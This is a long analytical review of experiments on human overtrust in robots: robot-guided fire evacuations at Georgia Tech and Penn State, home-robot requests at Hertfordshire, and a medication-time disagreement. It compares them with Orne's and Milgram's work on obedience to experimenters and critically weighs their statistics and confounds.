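After the ten tasks, a fire broke out in the kitchen. Participants could let Jace deal with it, deal with it themselves, put it out with Jace, or leave with the robot and call the fire brigade. Among the 154 people included in the analysis, the choice depended on the robot's record (p = 0.001), though the association was moderate.

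The researchers used adjusted residuals to find where the differences lay. These measure how far a count is from what would be expected if the robot's record made no difference, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to be chance. The residual for "I do not trust Jace" was −3.5 after a flawless record, 2.7 when the errors were severe at both the beginning and end of the story, and 0.0 when they were small throughout. People who had seen only small errors tended to prefer working with the robot, but not significantly.

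The evidence that the order of the errors matters is weaker. In 2017 the researchers suggested that severe errors did more damage at the start than at the end, but the 2018 article says that this trend was not statistically significant.

These answers are closer to self-reported trust than to compliance, because the options used the word "trust" and nobody had to follow the robot. The coding is also debatable, because the researchers treated leaving and calling the fire brigade as trusting neither the robot nor oneself, when it may just have been the most sensible choice.

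Robinette and colleagues expected a robot that never reached the exit to lose more trust than one that arrived late, but in the mazes the two failures had almost the same effect. In the survival maze, the character normally died after either failure, when the 60 seconds ran out. People may have judged the robot by the consequences of its failure rather than by how it failed.

The size of the error does not explain why the results differed between the two offices, because the robot made much the same detour in both. If people in the building followed the robot because a detour is a small mistake, people online should have followed it too.

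### What changed between the screen and the building

The scenario in both offices included a robot guide, a meeting room, an alarm and a choice of exits, but the offices differed in many other ways.

| Feature | Virtual office | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Felt danger | A warning on screen that the participant would not survive | Real smoke and a real alarm, but low ratings for realism |
| The robot | An image on a screen | A machine standing in the hallway |
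| The experimenter | Nobody nearby | At the front door |
| Before the alarm | A question about how well the robot had guided | A survey about robots, then a magazine article |
| Permission to refuse | Any path allowed, with no effect on pay | The request to follow the robot never withdrawn |
| The other way out | An exit sign in plain view | The front door, along a hallway with smoke in it |

It is unclear whether feeling in danger made people more or less likely to follow a robot that had failed. The maze experiments suggest that people who feel more at risk are less forgiving of a failed robot. By that reasoning, people in the building followed because they felt less danger than people playing a game, which is possible given how unrealistic many found the fire. Alternatively, real smoke may have caused a kind of stress that a screen cannot, and made people more inclined to follow the robot.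 Nobody measured fear on the same scale in both settings. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that online participants were probably at home or somewhere else safe, and that it is hard to know which setting better represents a real emergency.

A robot's physical presence could make it harder to refuse. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. However, people still rate a robot lower for its errors when it is physically present. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work.

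When the robot failed to deliver materials, average self-reported trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 on a 100-point scale. After it showed a sad face and apologised, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. On a task in which the robot gathered information, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1, then recovered 38% of the loss. Every participant got the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. The ratings also come from a laboratory task with no emergency. People in the Georgia Tech building might have given similar ratings and still followed the robot.

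The short question about the robot's guidance may have affected people's choices, because it made them judge the robot and explain their judgement moments before they chose. It may also help explain why early apologies failed, since it came after the apology and gave people a reason to think about the mistake again. Nayyar and Wagner shortened their survey but kept the yes-or-no question, so they did not test either effect.

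The statement that any path was allowed is directly relevant to deference to the experimenter, because it meant people could leave the robot without disobeying anyone or losing money. Nobody gave participants that permission in the building.

But permission to refuse does not by itself make people abandon a failed robot. In the money maze, participants had an open choice between using the robot and going alone, and 70% still chose the robot that had failed them. If permission matters, it probably works together with higher stakes or a clearer alternative.

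The researcher at the building's front door also complicates matters, because having someone there should have made refusing easier for people who wanted help and harder for people who were embarrassed to break off the task. Neither effect applied online.

Because all these features changed at once, comparing the two offices cannot show which feature made people follow. Even if each of the first five were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the offices cover only two. The easiest combination to test next would be the smoke-filled hallway with one added sentence telling participants that they may take any path. If that sentence alone cut following after a detour from 95% to 50%, an experiment with 20 people in each group would detect the change almost nine times out of ten.

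## The Penn State evacuations with alarms, crowds and explanations

Wagner's group at Pennsylvania State University later ran evacuations in a real office and in simulations. In the office, an alarm sounded but the robot had made no mistake beforehand, so the results show how readily people follow a robot they have no reason to doubt. The simulations added a mistake and, in some versions, a crowd running the other way.

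### An alarm in a quiet office

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Participants received $50 and knew they would interact with a robot, but not that there would be an emergency. An experimenter introduced each of them to the robot and left once it set off. The robot led the participant to a cubicle and stayed in the room. Four minutes after the participant sat down to read, the smoke alarms went off. The robot turned towards the door, gestured with its arms and set out for an unfamiliar exit that was farther away than the entrance. Both had exit signs.

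When one robot led one person, 12 of 14 people followed. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* reports a rate of 95.28% for the whole study, which had 112 participants. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, so about five people probably did not follow, and the count probably leaves out a few participants, perhaps from exploratory trials. Some people took part in groups and may have followed one another, so the rate may reflect fewer than 106 independent decisions.

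None of the conditions the team has described included a witnessed failure. The project slides, *Interactive and collaborative robot-assisted emergency evacuations* (Wagner, Zhu and Lin), list two factors: whether people were alone or in groups, and whether one robot led them or several directed them in turn. Nayyar and Wagner had already written in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019) that their first physical tests would leave out robot mistakes. Their later plans, in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), include a robot that changes direction during the evacuation, a closed door, and actors who ignore the robot. The change of direction comes closest to an error, but people could easily take it for a response to new information.

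The 95% is therefore a baseline, and it is already close to the maximum. At that rate, 13 people in a row would all follow the robot about half the time (0.9528¹³ ≈ 0.53), so it is not surprising that all 13 people with an efficient robot at Georgia Tech followed it. A study could still detect a drop from this baseline. By the earlier calculation, it would need about 94 people to detect a drop from 95% to 75%. The Penn State team recruited 114, enough to have tested the effect of a detour if it had made that the main comparison.

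At Georgia Tech, people followed even an efficient robot more often in the building than on screen. Real smoke was one possible reason. But in the Penn State baseline, nearly everyone followed the robot after an alarm, without smoke or a countdown, so people don't need a frightening scene to follow a robot in a real building. Danger might still matter after a failure, as Ullrich and colleagues suspect. People may also have been deferring to the researcher, who had introduced the robot as their guide, and nobody had said they could ignore it.

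However, few people may follow a robot even when it is physically present. In his 2021 review, Wagner describes an earlier test by another team in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot's guidance.

### A robot and a crowd going different ways

For the 2019 simulation, Nayyar and Wagner recruited 480 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned 60 to each of eight conditions. A robot took each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a figure eight around an office. Participants answered a question about how well the robot had guided them, then learned of an emergency from a screen and had 40 seconds to get out. The robot directed them to the right, and in half the conditions a crowd of animated people ran to the left. The two exits were equally far away, and participants could see neither from where they stood.

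Robots guided people in one of two ways. In "shepherding", a single robot led the way and stopped or came closer if the person did not follow. In a "handoff", three identical robots stood along the route and each pointed towards the next stage. The researchers counted people as following if they ended up in the corridor the robot had indicated. Those counted as not following include people whose intention was unclear when time ran out, so not all of them had refused.

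| Robot's method and record | Followed, no crowd | Followed, crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherding, no mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Shepherding, after a detour | 60% | 12% |
| Handoff, no mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Handoff, after a detour | 19% | 3% |

Most people followed the crowd in three of the four conditions with a crowd. The share was 78% when a shepherding robot had made a detour, and 87% to 90% when the robots used handoffs. Only a shepherding robot that had made no errors attracted more people than the crowd.

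Without a crowd, the detour reduced following of the shepherding robot by 15 percentage points, which could be chance (95% interval from an increase of about 2 points to a decrease of 32). With a crowd, it reduced following by 33 points (18 to 48). The difference between the two effects is uncertain (p ≈ 0.11), but it is in the direction one would expect if people were comparing the robot with the alternative. When people see nobody else and have 40 seconds to find an exit, even a guide they doubt may be better than none. A crowd gives them another option, so a modest doubt about the robot can change their decision.

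The lack of a marked exit in plain view may also explain why participants in the Penn State simulation were more forgiving than those in Georgia Tech's virtual office, which had one. With no crowd, 60% followed the robot at Penn State, while only 24% followed a silent robot after a detour in the virtual office. People had similarly poor opinions of the robots' guidance. In pilot studies for the Penn State simulation, 64% rated the figure eight as bad guidance, and the same share in the virtual office denied that the robot had done a good job. But the Penn State robot also came to participants and led them, so the missing exit sign may not account for the whole difference.

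The comparison also makes it less likely that the survey question just before the emergency discouraged people from following the robot in the virtual office. The Penn State researchers asked much the same question at the same point, and most people still followed the robot when there was no crowd.

Following the crowd may have been a reasoned choice. People running from a fire may have seen where it is, and Nayyar and Wagner acknowledge that the crowd's movement gave participants information they would not otherwise have had. The crowd also started running at once and at a fixed speed, which Nayyar and Wagner later called unlikely because most emergencies begin with confusion and a search for information. Fewer participants might have followed a more hesitant crowd. A map in Wagner's review shows that some participants apparently set off towards the robot's exit and then turned to follow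 the crowd.

The simulated rates are a poor guide to what people do in a building. In the simulation, when the robot made no mistakes and no crowd competed with it, the share of people who followed was 48 percentage points lower with handoffs than with shepherding. Several robots also guided people in the real office, but only about five participants in the whole study did not follow, so the difference between the two methods must have been far smaller there. The effects of crowds and detours could also be smaller in a real building, and Wagner reports "mixed results" from physical experiments that tried to confirm his group's simulations.

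### What the robot's explanation added

In 2020, Nayyar and colleagues used the least favourable version of the shepherding simulation, in which the robot had made a detour and a crowd was running the other way. This time the robot displayed one of four messages. In all four it asked whether the person would like to follow, and in three it added a reason. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

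| Message | Followed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 59 | 12% |
| A request to follow, with no reason | 13 of 59 | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is a "placebic" explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no useful information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found in 1978 that such reasons can be enough to make people agree to a request. The evidence for the same effect here is weak. The placebic reason added only 3 points to the bare request, and neither message differed significantly from silence. The silent group also came from the 2019 experiment, so differences between the two sets of recruits could explain some of the gap. The abstract nevertheless states that even uninformative messages make people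 more likely to follow, while the conclusion leaves the question to future work.

The content of the message had a clearer effect. More people followed the robot as the messages became more informative, and a test for a steady trend across the four messages gives p ≈ 0.007. The comparison between "robot" and "emergency robot" is especially relevant to authority, because the second message reminded people of the robot's official role. Following was 7 points higher with that message, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4). It was another 12 points higher when the robot claimed to know the closest exit, which could also be chance (p ≈ 0.16). With that claim, about as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd (46%).

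In a second experiment with 116 people, a fuller account of the robot's knowledge did not appear to persuade more of them to follow it. It might have done so if people follow because they think the robot knows more than they do. The long message said that the robot knew where the emergency was, had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the closest unblocked one. Of those who saw it, 39% followed, compared with 42% of those who saw the short claim about the closest exit. The long message also added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. People may accept a short claim as readily as a detailed one, or the countdown may not have left them time to take in the details.

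Across the four messages in the first experiment, 47% of participants said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance after the emergency began, but only 31% ended up in its corridor. Some may have started with the robot and then changed direction. Just 38% believed the robot would find an exit quickly.

### What people do in real fires

Researchers have studied behaviour in fires since the 1950s and have found that panic is rare, contrary to popular belief. People often ignore or misinterpret the first signs of a fire. They look for information, warn and help each other, and sometimes walk through smoke. Nayyar and Wagner cite work by the fire researcher Erica Kuligowski, who found that people tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm, orderly way. Wagner and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on people's habit of leaving by a familiar door.

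People in real fires sometimes fail to notice exit signs even when there is no robot, so the fact that few participants in the Georgia Tech building noticed theirs is weak evidence that the robot had narrowed their attention.

The Penn State papers differ on how stress affects evacuees. Nayyar and colleagues write that most people move calmly to an exit and that few, if any, react irrationally. In his 2021 review, Wagner describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and "pliable", and says they react to a robot without considering its performance. If he is right, a robot's earlier mistakes should matter little to people who are frightened enough.

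The claim that people in danger do nothing is easily confused with the claim that they do whatever they are told. The evidence that they do nothing is mixed. Nayyar and colleagues cite a model by the psychologist John Leach in which sensory overload and denial lead about 75% of people to respond to a disaster with inaction at first. Disaster researchers, however, consider widespread "disaster shock", in which people are too stunned to act, a myth that is true of only a small minority. Inaction can also have a simpler cause. Wagner notes that many people assume an alarm is false, and that some were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993.

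These results don't establish that stress makes people obedient. Someone who ignores an alarm because they think it is false has made a judgement, even if it is a bad one. At Penn State, nearly everyone got up and followed the robot after an alarm they might well have thought was false, so fear is an unlikely explanation. Stress may have had some effect in Georgia Tech's smoke-filled evacuation, but it is not needed to explain why people follow a robot that has made no mistakes.

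### Authority or the clearest cue

An alarm signals that something is wrong but not where to go. The Penn State office had no crowd to copy and no staff to ask, but the robot was in the room, turning towards the door and gesturing. People looking for direction would probably notice it first. That could overcome their habit of using a familiar door, whether or not they saw the robot as an authority.

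The simulations support this simpler account. Many people followed a crowd going the other way instead of the robot, even when the robot had made no mistake. Robots that looked identical attracted very different numbers of people depending on whether they led the way or pointed from a fixed position. If the robot's influence came mainly from its official appearance, how it guided people should have mattered less.

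Authority can still make a clear instruction more influential, at least when a human gives it. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment*, Vancetti, Lovreglio and colleagues (2025) put 131 people through a simulated fire in an underground metro station, where they made a total of 1,048 choices. Fire wardens' instructions and the movement of other people both affected which exit participants chose. The wardens' influence varied with how much authority participants thought the wardens had.

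Researchers could test whether a robot has authority of its own by replacing it with a motorised arrow that moves, lights up and points just as clearly. If people follow the arrow as often, the robot's authority adds little. The result could also guide design, since Wagner recommends that evacuation robots behave like authority figures. A clear arrow might get people out as effectively without encouraging them to think a machine has judgement it lacks.

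### Fires and shootings in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers stage more threatening emergencies than they could in a real building. Sheeran and Wagner, in *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station* (2023), gave nine people a virtual tour of the International Space Station with a small flying robot. The robot took a wrong turn into an airlock and admitted its mistake. Later it pointed out that airlock as the safest place in an emergency. When a fire broke out, emergency lights marked the way to that airlock, but the robot asked people to follow it through the fire to a different one, and all nine did.

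This is evidence against the idea that people simply follow the clearest cue, because the lights offered an obvious alternative and the robot was contradicting its own advice. But nine out of nine is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 34%, and there was no comparison group that toured the station with a robot that made no mistakes. Participants were also not very frightened, as their average fear rating rose from 2.2 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale. They may have kept following the robot because they had just spent the whole tour doing so.

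The most recent evacuation experiments do not vary how reliable a robot is. Vancetti and colleagues studied human wardens. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested 56 people in a virtual hotel corridor with four robots that tried to get out of the way. It varied how the robots moved, and people preferred robots that pulled aside to robots that froze or drove down the middle.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that addresses two weaknesses of the earlier experiments. Participants tour virtual university buildings with a robot, which gives them explicit permission to leave it by telling them they can go anywhere and use any visible exit. The robot then makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. In one condition, the robot says it will power down, which shows what people do without its advice. In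 the other two, a humanoid or a more mechanical robot tells people to hide instead of using nearby exits, then tries to lead them towards the gunman.

In one study of virtual emergencies from Holbrook's laboratory, over half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced's profile *How I AI*. People were also significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, which suggests that appearance matters even if an official label adds little. The profile does not compare the delays with what people did when the robot powered down, so some participants might have stayed anyway. Every participant in the shooting design also sees the robot make mistakes, so measuring the effect of those mistakes would require another group whose robot completes the tour without getting lost.

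## Home robots that err and then make strange requests

Most of the experiments described so far used an alarm, a countdown or both. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes a University of Hertfordshire experiment that used neither. In a furnished house, a robot made mistakes and then asked visitors to do odd things to a friend's belongings. The mistakes lowered people's opinion of the robot but did little to change whether they did what it asked.

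### Lunch at a friend's house

A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), describes the visit. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came to the house one at a time, each playing a guest who had arrived to make lunch with a friend. The friend was still out, so they dealt with the friend's robotic assistant.

The robot first did ordinary tasks that showed how well it worked. In the correct condition, it did what the participant selected and drove smoothly to its destination. In the faulty condition, it carried out a selection incorrectly and sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

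The robot then made the same four requests in both conditions. It asked people to throw away a pile of unopened letters from the dining table and to pour orange juice into a plant. Next it invited them to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to log in to the friend's account.

People rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, so they had evidently noticed its errors. Yet most people carried out the requests in both conditions, and their willingness did not differ significantly between the two. In the money maze, too, self-reported trust fell much further than use of the robot.

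Twenty-seven of the 40 people poured the juice. Because not everyone complied, this comparison is more informative about whether errors reduce compliance than the one at Georgia Tech, where everyone followed the robot.

The share of people who poured the juice could still have fallen by a fair amount without the experiment detecting it. Suppose each condition had 20 people. With 27 people pouring the juice in total, a split of 17 to 10 between the conditions would have been significant (p ≈ 0.04), but a split of 16 to 11 would not (p ≈ 0.18). Even if the same share had poured the juice in both conditions, the true difference could have been as large as 29 percentage points either way. The experiment would probably have detected a drop as large as the 47 points in Georgia Tech's virtual office, but probably not a drop of 15 or 20 points.

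### The request mattered more than the record

The type of request did make a significant difference. People were less willing to do things they could not undo. They could take the letters back out of the bin and put the laptop back on the table, but they could not get the juice out of the soil. The password request is harder to classify because a visitor would still remember what was in the account after logging out.

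In terms of the risk equation, people seem to have responded more to L, the size of the possible loss, than to p, the chance that the robot was wrong. This is evidence that they had not stopped thinking altogether. However, the requests differed in more than reversibility, so this is not a clean test of its effect. For example, unopened letters might be junk mail, but it is hard to think of a good reason to give a plant orange juice.

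Visitors also had a sensible reason to give the robot's record little weight. A robot that drives the wrong way may have a bad sensor, which is almost no evidence of whether its owner wants some letters thrown out. The robot belonged to the friend and had the friend's password, so a visitor could reasonably suppose that the friend had told it what to do. People at Georgia Tech might have reasoned the same way and treated a detour to a meeting room as irrelevant to a fire exit.

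The requests also probably did not test trust as Wagner and colleagues define it, which requires the person who depends on the robot to be the one at risk. In the house, the friend stood to lose the letters, the plant and some privacy, while the visitor risked little more than embarrassment. The friend was also fictional. A reviewer of the original paper similarly objected that trust requires people to have something at stake. Salem and colleagues reply that even a real risk might not help, because participants might feel safe in any study that a university had approved.

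### How the visitors explained themselves

The researchers asked participants to explain each decision in their own words and sorted the answers into three categories, which could overlap. A second coder sorted a quarter of the answers and largely agreed with the first.

| Type of explanation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot": following instructions without questioning them | 26 | 65% |
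| It was an experiment, or they would not normally have done it | 8 | 20% |
| Regret about what they had done | 6 | 15% |

The "autopilot" category combines two states of mind. One participant thought the request odd but "did not question the decision", which suggests that they never weighed it. Another reported feeling obliged to follow the robot's instructions. Either could also be a case of responsibility shift, but the answers don't show whether the participants felt less responsible at the time. Those who expressed regret apparently felt responsible afterwards.

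Deference to the experimenter probably influenced more people than the 20% who mentioned the experiment. Salem and colleagues never asked directly whether people had complied because they were in a study, and they acknowledge that the true number may be higher. Some participants brought up Milgram's obedience experiments. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. One said that you trust a robot to have been programmed to do the right thing, and people in the Georgia Tech building had said much the same about their guide.

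Novelty may also explain why people complied. Some participants said in interviews that they were so absorbed in the experience that they would have done anything the robot asked. If novelty was the reason, compliance should decline as people get used to the robot, but a single visit cannot show whether it does.

In later Hertfordshire work, participants met the robot more than once. *A matter of consequences* covers the storyboard study of the home robot Jace and a study in which six people interacted with a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. It concludes that errors damaged trust more when they were severe and came early. *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot* (2020) also used repeated interactions. The robot made severe errors on either the first or the last day, and an emergency then tested whether people would trust it. The loss of trust again depended on when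 the errors happened. These errors were meant to be serious, whereas the faulty robot in the lunch experiment was mostly clumsy. A worse failure might have reduced compliance there too, but six people are too few to establish that.

### Looking to the experimenter

*Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, reports a small student replication at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants asked a robot called Fetch to bring them soap, a water bottle and an apple. They then asked where each item belonged, and the robot pointed to a place in the kitchen. Depending on the group, it did both jobs correctly, got everything wrong, or got the first two items wrong and the third right. Its wrong answers were obvious, such as indicating that the soap belonged in the fridge.

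People complied about as often with the robot that got everything wrong as with the one that made no mistakes. But those with faultier robots hesitated more and often looked to the experimenters for confirmation before doing something risky. People often balked at throwing a full bottle of dish soap in the trash.

Those glances suggest that the robot's errors did affect people, and that they thought the experimenters could resolve their doubts. An experimenter who says nothing when a participant looks up may seem to be giving permission. The three people who went to the front door and questioned the experimenter during the Georgia Tech fire may have wanted the same reassurance.

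The evidence is thin, however. The average ratings are all multiples of one third, so each group probably had only about three people. Differences in trust were not significant, and the partly faulty robot got the highest ratings. Kannan and colleagues suspect that people saw it as improving, because its one correct action came last. The requests were also mild, and all the participants were students at a technical university.

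A later experiment in the Hertfordshire house tested whether it matters who people think is controlling the robot. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues told 16 people that a Pepper robot was acting on its own and 17 that a person was operating it. They showed the second group the control room, and an operator came in to adjust the robot before each task. A person actually controlled the robot in both conditions. The robot made no staged navigation errors, so the experiment did not test whether people comply with a robot after seeing it fail.

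| What participants did | Told it was autonomous | Told a person controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the robot an identity document | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Filled the bowl for the friend's cat | 13 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| Played Sudoku | 14 of 16 | 15 of 17 |
| Joined the robot in a dance | 7 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

None of the differences was significant. If people obey a robot because they see a researcher behind it, those who had met the operator should have complied more, and there is no sign that they did. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also knew they were in a study, and the experimenter had told them the robot would give the instructions. By obeying the robot, they were therefore doing what the experimenter had asked, whoever controlled it. Fallahi and colleagues suggest that people may have complied because they saw it as part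 of their role.

Participants could fill the cat's bowl from one of two bottles, one holding a red liquid and the other a clear liquid labelled as diluted cleaning solution. If a participant showed the robot both, it recommended the clear one. The 24 people counted as filling the bowl include users of either bottle, so 24 is not the number willing to give a cat cleaning solution on the robot's advice.

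Fewer than half of the participants danced. If people comply with home robots mainly because they are playing along, the dance should have been one of the more popular requests. Politeness also doesn't seem to make people do whatever a robot suggests. But participants may have found dancing more embarrassing than showing an identity document, in which case playfulness and politeness could still matter when a request is less embarrassing.

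### Compliance without a hurry

Most people in the lunch experiment did what a visibly faulty robot asked, even though nobody faced a deadline or a threat and the robot was a household assistant. People therefore don't need time pressure, fear or the official look of an emergency guide to comply with a robot after it errs. Diffusion of responsibility cannot explain the result, because participants took part individually.

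It is less certain how far this carries over to a fire, because throwing away a stranger's letters differs from walking through smoke, and time pressure could still matter in a fire. The closest evidence from an evacuation is Nayyar and Wagner's version of the virtual office without an alarm, where half of the participants or fewer followed the robot after its detour.

Visitors to the Hertfordshire robot house may have followed the robot's requests out of politeness, play or deference to the experimenter, since they were asked to pretend they were a friend's guests and a researcher had arranged the visit. Experiments on demand characteristics are better suited to separating these motives, because they vary what people think the researcher wants. The Hertfordshire study varied only how well the robot worked.

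### A robot in the room

The visitors also had a physical robot in front of them, which may have made refusal harder. In the 2011 experiment mentioned earlier, by Wilma Bainbridge and her colleagues, a humanoid robot told people to throw books in the trash, either from the same room or over a live video feed. People greeted it and cooperated readily in both cases, but they were more likely to throw the books away if it was in the room.

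This is useful because the request was as strange as those in the Hertfordshire house. The robot's physical presence made little difference to ordinary cooperation but a clear difference to whether people followed an instruction they had reason to resist. Presence could therefore help explain why people at Georgia Tech followed even an efficient robot more often in the building than on a screen. Part of the effect might have a simpler cause than social pressure, such as people finding it harder to tell on video what the robot wanted.

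But Bainbridge and her colleagues did not stage a failure. A robot's physical presence might raise compliance by the same amount whether or not the robot has erred, or it might raise compliance more after an error. Only the second possibility would explain why the detour mattered so much in the virtual office and apparently so little in the building. To test which is right, an experiment would need four groups, with a reliable or a faulty robot, either in the room or on a screen. If a failure cut compliance by 40 points on the screen and by 10 in the room, presence would be reducing the effect of the failure. If it cut compliance by 40 points in both, presence could explain why compliance was generally higher in the building, but not why the failure seemed to matter so little there.

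### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

Salem and colleagues worried that a malfunctioning robot might remind a person with dementia to take the same dose several times. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on a milder version of this problem, in which a robot and a person disagree about when a dose is due. It analyses the answers of 176 people who watched an online video of a family healthcare robot, shot from the point of view of a fictional user who has just come home. The robot says that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers that the medication is due at 5 pm.

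Participants saw one of four versions. The robot was either sociable, with greetings and gestures, or businesslike. When the user questioned the time, the robot either repeated its information or explained where the information came from and showed system records. Participants then imagined being the user and said when they would take the medication.

Of the 176 participants, 113 (64%) chose the robot's time and 53 (30%) chose the remembered time. Neither the robot's sociability nor its explanation made a significant difference. Participants also gave the reason they thought most likely for the disagreement, and their choices varied greatly with that reason.

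| Most likely reason for the disagreement | People | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A fault or wrong information in the robot | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| A clock change | 16 | 10 (63%) |

Wang and colleagues describe people who suspected a malfunction or interference as still likely to follow the robot, and treat this as a sign of overtrust. Of the 70 people who thought the robot was faulty or that someone had changed its information, 28 (40%) chose the robot's time for taking medication. That is a lot of people to follow a device they doubt, but the figures also support nearly the opposite emphasis, since most people with doubts did not choose the robot's time. People who blamed the robot were 42 percentage points less likely to choose its time than people who blamed the user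 (95% interval roughly 23 to 60).

Participants chose a time before they gave a reason, so it is hard to tell whether they suspected the user's memory before or after making the choice. Someone who had just sided with the robot may then have blamed the user's memory to justify the choice.

The researchers assigned the robot's explanations at random, which allows a partial check on whether people's reasons determined their choices. With explanations, the share who blamed the user fell from 50% to 22%, and the share who thought someone else had changed the information rose from 5% to 35%. If reasons determined choices as strongly as the table suggests, this shift alone should have lowered the share choosing the robot's time by about 15 points. That share fell by 10 points, from 69% to 59%, which is close to the prediction. The explanations may therefore have made people somewhat more willing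 to overrule the robot, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Participants only said what they would do, and none of them took a pill or faced the consequences. They also learned what the user remembered from a video, which is easier to set aside than one's own memory of a daily routine. Someone at home might side with their memory more often, or might give in more readily to a robot that was in the room and kept reminding them.

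Self-reported trust differed little between the two groups. People who chose the robot's time rated its performance at 4.68 on average on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 4.25 for people who chose the remembered time, and the difference was not significant. Ratings and behaviour were also out of step in the Hertfordshire house, where ratings fell without a clear change in behaviour.

Participants also never learned whether the medication was due at 4 pm or 5 pm, so the disagreement did not show them that the robot had failed. An electronic schedule is often more reliable than memory, and the video did not suggest that taking the dose an hour early would be dangerous. Someone who doubted the robot could therefore still reasonably choose its time. Without knowing which time was right, or how much harm an hour's error would do, nobody can tell how much of the 64% was overtrust.

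## Robots in the experimenter's role

Someone who follows a lost robot in an experiment may be obeying the researcher who asked them to. Unlike most of the other explanations, this one predicts that a failure will have little effect on whether people follow the robot. A detour is evidence about the robot, but it gives people no reason to think the researcher wants them to stop following the robot.

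### What people will do for an experiment

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne describes looking for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse it, and failing to find one. He gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet. The experimenter took away their watches and said he would return eventually. He gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. In another version, people were given cards with instructions to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They still continued for hours, and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

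These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they suggest how a volunteer might see a robot's mistake. If people can find a purpose in tearing up their own work, they may also decide that a robot circling the wrong room twice is part of the test, and carry on.

Orne thought that volunteers want to be "good subjects" who help the study succeed, so they look for cues about what it is meant to show. The Georgia Tech researchers had said they were testing how well the robot could guide people, and when the alarm went off, the robot lit up and pointed. A volunteer could reasonably guess that the researchers wanted people to follow it. But Orne also suspected that very obvious cues backfire, because people who notice what the experimenter expects try hard not to be swayed by it. Very obvious demand characteristics could therefore make people less likely to follow a robot.

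Volunteers also assume that a laboratory will keep them safe. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) asked students in Sydney to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid at an assistant. A hidden sheet of glass protected the students from the snake. The experimenter washed their hands straight after the coin task and secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before they threw it.

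The study was about hypnosis, but the groups relevant here were not hypnotised. All six people who were pretending to be hypnotised attempted every task. Among six ordinary volunteers whom the experimenter treated as if he expected them to comply, five attempted both acid tasks. Among six whom he treated as if he expected them to refuse, one attempted both. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08), and the experimenter also pressed the second group less hard. University colleagues who were not taking part in the study refused even to take out the coin.

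Nearly everyone who attempted the tasks said they had felt quite safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. They assumed that someone had removed the snake's venom, that the acid was fake, or that the assistant would duck. People in the smoke-filled hallway at Georgia Tech could also have assumed, correctly, that the researchers would keep them safe, in which case the robot's earlier performance would hardly have mattered to them.

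But feeling safe doesn't explain which way people go. Participants in the virtual office were at no risk either, and three quarters of them stopped following the robot after its detour. If nothing bad can happen, a volunteer may go wherever the researcher seems to want. Only the online participants had permission to take any path. Orne and Evans cite an earlier experiment in which people kept eating unpleasant crackers longer than others who knew they could stop at any time.

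### When the experimenter leaves

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 show that obedience depends heavily on having the experimenter nearby. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The other person was an actor and received no shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists how many people reached the maximum of 450 volts in each version of the experiment.

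| Who was giving instructions | Went to the maximum |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Experimenter called away, leaving recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Experimenter called away, leaving a phone number | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Experimenter called away, having put another "volunteer" in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
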